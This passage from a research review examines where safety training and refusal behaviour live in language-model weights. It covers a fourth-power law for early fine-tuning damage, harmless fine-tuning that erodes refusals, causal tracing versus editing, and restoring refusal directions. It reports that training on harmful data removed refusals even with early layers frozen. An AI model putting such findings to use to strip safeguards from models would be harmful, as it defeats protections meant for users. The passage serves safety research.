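$$\frac{dx}{d\tau} = 1 + \gamma y, \qquad \frac{dy}{d\tau} = \gamma x$$

At the start, $y$ doesn't move at all. But $x$ grows roughly as $\tau$, which makes $y$ grow roughly as $\gamma \tau^2/2$. If moving $y$ away from 0 costs $\lambda y^2/2$ in safety, the damage is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma \tau^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\lambda \gamma^2 \tau^4}{8}$$

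Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues prove more generally that, early in training, damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. A defence that checks only the first steps, or removes the sensitive directions from the initial update, would detect no problem.

The argument shows convincingly that fine-tuning that starts out safe may not stay safe, but it is less clear whether it explains the observed failures. The proof assumes that the original model is optimal for every safety skill, although the researchers say that weaker conditions are enough. It also depends on the curvature condition, which may hold for some datasets and not others. That would be consistent with the finding that training on general instructions weakened refusals much more often than training on maths problems did.

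The timing fits the fourth-power law less well. In the harmless fine-tuning runs of Cao and colleagues, about two-fifths of the rise in compliance came in the first eighth of training. If damage grew with the fourth power of time over the whole run, less than a thousandth of it would come in that first eighth. This doesn't refute the law, which covers only early training and describes the loss in the proof rather than compliance. But the phase it describes would have to be very short, or else these updates moved towards the sensitive weights from the start.

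Springer and colleagues and Ponkshe and colleagues use different criteria for a safety subspace, which is why they seem to disagree about whether one exists. The curvature argument requires directions to which safety is sensitive, but those directions can also affect other abilities. If the same directions strongly affect both safety and maths, the argument can still apply, and removing them from an update would reduce maths ability, as Ponkshe and colleagues found.

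### The place to edit can be somewhere else

Even if researchers established where a model computes refusal, developers would not necessarily know which weights to change. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that locating where a model stores a fact, such as which country Paris is in, does not necessarily show which weights to edit to change that fact.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" used causal tracing, which first adds noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model can no longer complete the sentence correctly. Restoring the original activations a few layers at a time then shows how much those layers contribute to the right answer. For 652 facts in GPT-J, the paper compared these results with how well editing the MLP weights at different layers overwrote each fact.

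The tracing result for a fact was almost unrelated to the success of editing it. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, a standard place to edit, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13).

Part of the reason is that edits succeeded at nearly every layer, with average scores above 96% at all but the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. In practice, this also means an edit can override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it, just as changing either layer of the toy model produces the same refusals.

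Refusal may work similarly. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes a version of Llama-2-7b-chat fine-tuned on medical data. Fine-tuning can move the layer at which researchers find the refusal direction, so they wrote the original chat model's direction into the fine-tuned model's weights at the new layer. The old direction was still useful there. The success rate of one automated attack fell from 31 to 4, and another measure of attack success fell from 18.4% to 10.8%, though a third rose from 1.4% to 2.8%.

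Protecting weights can fail for the same reason. This may be why training Llama-3.1-8B on harmful data still removed its refusals when its first 18 layers were frozen.

### Three readings of safety training

One interpretation is that safety training adds a small amount of behaviour to a model that otherwise stays the same. If so, copying a small set of weights should transfer refusal, and protecting those weights should preserve it. Removing them should restore the base model's behaviour and do little other damage. The MLP changes that act mainly on unsafe inputs fit this interpretation, as do the small sets of weights whose removal makes safety collapse. The importance of the first few tokens of an answer also fits, though it shows where in the text safety acts and doesn't locate it in the weights.

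The copying experiment is evidence against the idea that safety training makes only a thin addition to the model. Copying any one small block of weights transferred at most 13 of 100 refusals, and copying all the MLPs together transferred only 61. The artificial models where the thin addition was clearest also had an unusually simple form of refusal to learn.

A second reading is that safety training changes how the model uses what it already represents. If so, harm should be about as decodable before safety training as after it, and the main change should be in what the model does with that information. Later fine-tuning could then weaken refusals while leaving harm decodable. These predictions have good support. Chat training strengthened refusal writing in all 18 model pairs that Weng and colleagues studied without making harm systematically easier to decode, and harm remains decodable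 in many models that have stopped refusing. GPT-2's toxic units are an especially clear case, since training changed when they fired but did not change the units themselves.

Rerouting may not explain every change. Crosscoders find some features that appear only in the chat model, though these could be existing features that now activate on different inputs. Base models already refuse some requests, so part of the route to refusal may exist before safety training and only need strengthening.

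The third reading is that safety training makes many small changes that work only in combination. If so, copying part of the weights should transfer only part of the behaviour, the effects of different parts should interact, and no simple subspace should separate safety from other abilities. The results of Zong and colleagues and Ponkshe and colleagues fit this reading, as does the shift in GPT-2, which came from tiny changes to many units. Small sets of critical weights are also consistent with it, because a distributed mechanism can still have essential parts.

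Rerouting describes what the change does, while the other two readings describe how widely it is spread, so rerouting is compatible with either. The evidence favours rerouting through many small changes, mostly in the MLPs. The evidence for rerouting is much stronger than the evidence that the changes are widely spread, which rests largely on weight-copying experiments with two pairs of models and on one way of defining a subspace.

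A more decisive experiment would start from a single base model and train two chat models on the same instructions, one with safety examples and one without. Researchers could then copy the same number of weights from each model into the other. If swapping a small set of weights made one model refuse and stopped the other from refusing, safety would depend on only a small change to the weights. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether that set is the same each time.
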